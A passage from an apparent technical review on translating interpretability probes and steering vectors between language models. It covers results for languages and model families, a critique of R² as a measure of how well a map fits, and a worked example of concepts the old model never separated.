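| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |

Both models have a working direction for Greek, so the failure of the smaller model's vector in the larger one comes from the map. Transfer was generally better for languages that were more common in web text, which suggests that the map was fitted on too little Greek and Czech text. Chen and colleagues didn't refit it on multilingual text to check. For French, the larger model's own vector worked much worse than the one mapped from the smaller model, so a model's own vector isn't always the upper limit for a transferred one.

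Steering chat models to follow instructions, such as on the format of an answer, transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the markers that separate turns in a chat don't occur in the web text used to fit the map. If so, some probes and steering directions for human-related concepts would have the same problem. The study of Claude's emotion vectors, for instance, took its main readings at the colon just before the reply.

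Concepts about people may also be harder to transfer than grammar. In the GPT-2 models, features for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features for sentence meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

### Between families of models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, translated directions for truthfulness and sentiment between three instruction-tuned models from different developers (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B). They fitted the maps between models on 12,800 neutral texts, using only the last token of each text so that they didn't have to match tokens between models that split text differently.

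The translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probes. They kept 65% to 79% of the d′ separation, compared with 88% to 98% for the harm probes that Tsatsos applied to distilled models without translation. The concepts and models differ, but probes seem to lose more separation when moved to a separately trained model than when applied to a distilled one.

Steering vectors transferred less well than probes. At equal side effects on unrelated text, a difference-of-means vector translated from another model had 44% to 93% of the effect of one computed in the target model itself. The probe kept a larger share of its performance than the steering vector in 11 of 12 comparisons, or 9 of 12 on the d′ scale. All 12 comparisons involve the same three models, so they are far from independent.

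Sadeghi and Becker also tested using the wrong map. Probes moved into Gemma with the steering map kept no more than 17% of the above-chance AUC, and one fell below chance. Steering vectors moved out of Gemma with the probe map had almost no effect. A researcher who used the wrong map could easily conclude that the models don't share the concept.

Even within one model, the direction that best detected truthfulness steered it poorly. When side effects were equal, it shifted answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference-of-means direction did. In Gemma, the difference-of-means direction barely detected truthfulness (AUC 0.60) but still steered it. Detecting and steering a concept in a new model may therefore require translating two vectors, each with its own map.

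A translated vector can steer the target model without resembling the target's own vector. After translation, the sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, yet they had about 70% of its steering effect. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports something similar for emotions, the most human-related concepts in these experiments. Maps fitted on neutral faces or generic photographs, without emotion labels, restored steering between models whose untranslated emotion vectors had a cosine of nearly zero, even where the translated vectors matched the target's only modestly.

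Studies disagree about whether a rotation is enough to map one model's representations onto another's. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) claims that the representations of language and vision models match approximately up to a rotation. Sadeghi and Becker's rotation-only map transferred probes between models about as well as their general map in 10 of 12 cases. But Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, found that a rotation predicted one model's activations from another's less accurately than a map fitted on randomly shuffled pairs. Both results can be true because a probe only has to rank examples correctly, while predicting an activation also requires getting the size of every coordinate right.

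### The text used to fit the map

Sadeghi and Becker found that their maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in activations on new neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. They acknowledge that some of the loss in steering may therefore come from the maps rather than from differences between the models.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this dependence on the fitting text more severely. They paired each of five teacher models with each of four smaller student models and fitted a map for each of the 20 pairs on 200 questions, either from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, or from a set of school mathematics problems. They scored the maps by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average activation. On new questions of the same kind, the average R² was 0.34 for TruthfulQA and 0.26 for mathematics. It fell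 to −3.83 when they applied the TruthfulQA maps to mathematics, and to −1.73 when they applied the mathematics maps to TruthfulQA.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of reasoning occupy orthogonal subspaces, but their results don't establish this. A prediction that followed every variation perfectly but was always off by 2.2 standard deviations would also have an R² of about −3.8. Such an offset is plausible, because average activations on mathematics and on trivia probably differ a lot. A constant error would matter much less for a probe or steering direction than the R² suggests, because it only shifts the probe's threshold and cancels out of the steering direction. Also, 200 examples are far too few to determine a map between activations with thousands of coordinates.

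R² was also a poor guide to whether a map was useful. On questions that only the teacher had answered correctly, Armstrong and colleagues blended the teacher's translated activations into the student's. With the best of 128 settings chosen for each pair of models, this corrected about 25% of the student's answers on average, but the correction rate was almost uncorrelated with the map's R² (−0.07). *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also injected one model's translated activations into another. It concludes that success depends on the architectures, and that this is a transfer of "the representational vehicle, not of meaning".

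Improving the fitting text would not solve every problem, because the new model may make distinctions that the old one lacked. Suppose the old model has one coordinate, equal to 1 for anyone in low spirits, which researchers have been using as a probe for depression. The new model has separate coordinates for grief and depression. In the fitting text, three-quarters of the people in low spirits are grieving and the rest are depressed.

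Regression gives h_A = h_B1 + h_B2, so the translated probe is (1, 1) and gives the same score for grief as for depression. The steering map sends the old direction to (0.75, 0.25), which pushes the new model mostly towards grief. If the researchers had fitted the maps on notes from a psychiatric clinic, where depression is more common, the steering direction would be different even though the models were the same. The probe would be (1, 1) whatever text they used, because the old model does not represent grief and depression separately.

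*VERS* (2026) found a similar limit with real models from the Qwen3 family. A steering direction translated from a model with 1.7 billion parameters made the reasoning of models with up to 235 billion parameters shorter and less hesitant. But the small model's tool for describing activations in words transferred only partly. Activations rebuilt from its descriptions explained 33% to 39% of the variance in two larger models, compared with 63% in the small one. The descriptions also contained little that was specific to the larger models.

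When a goal refers to people, a probe or steering direction translated from the old model still misses distinctions that model didn't make. Refitting it on the new model can capture those distinctions if the labels include them. In the example, refitting on a clinician's labels would give the probe (0, 1). The translated and refitted probes would then give different results for grieving people, and someone who knows what the original probe was meant to detect should review those cases.
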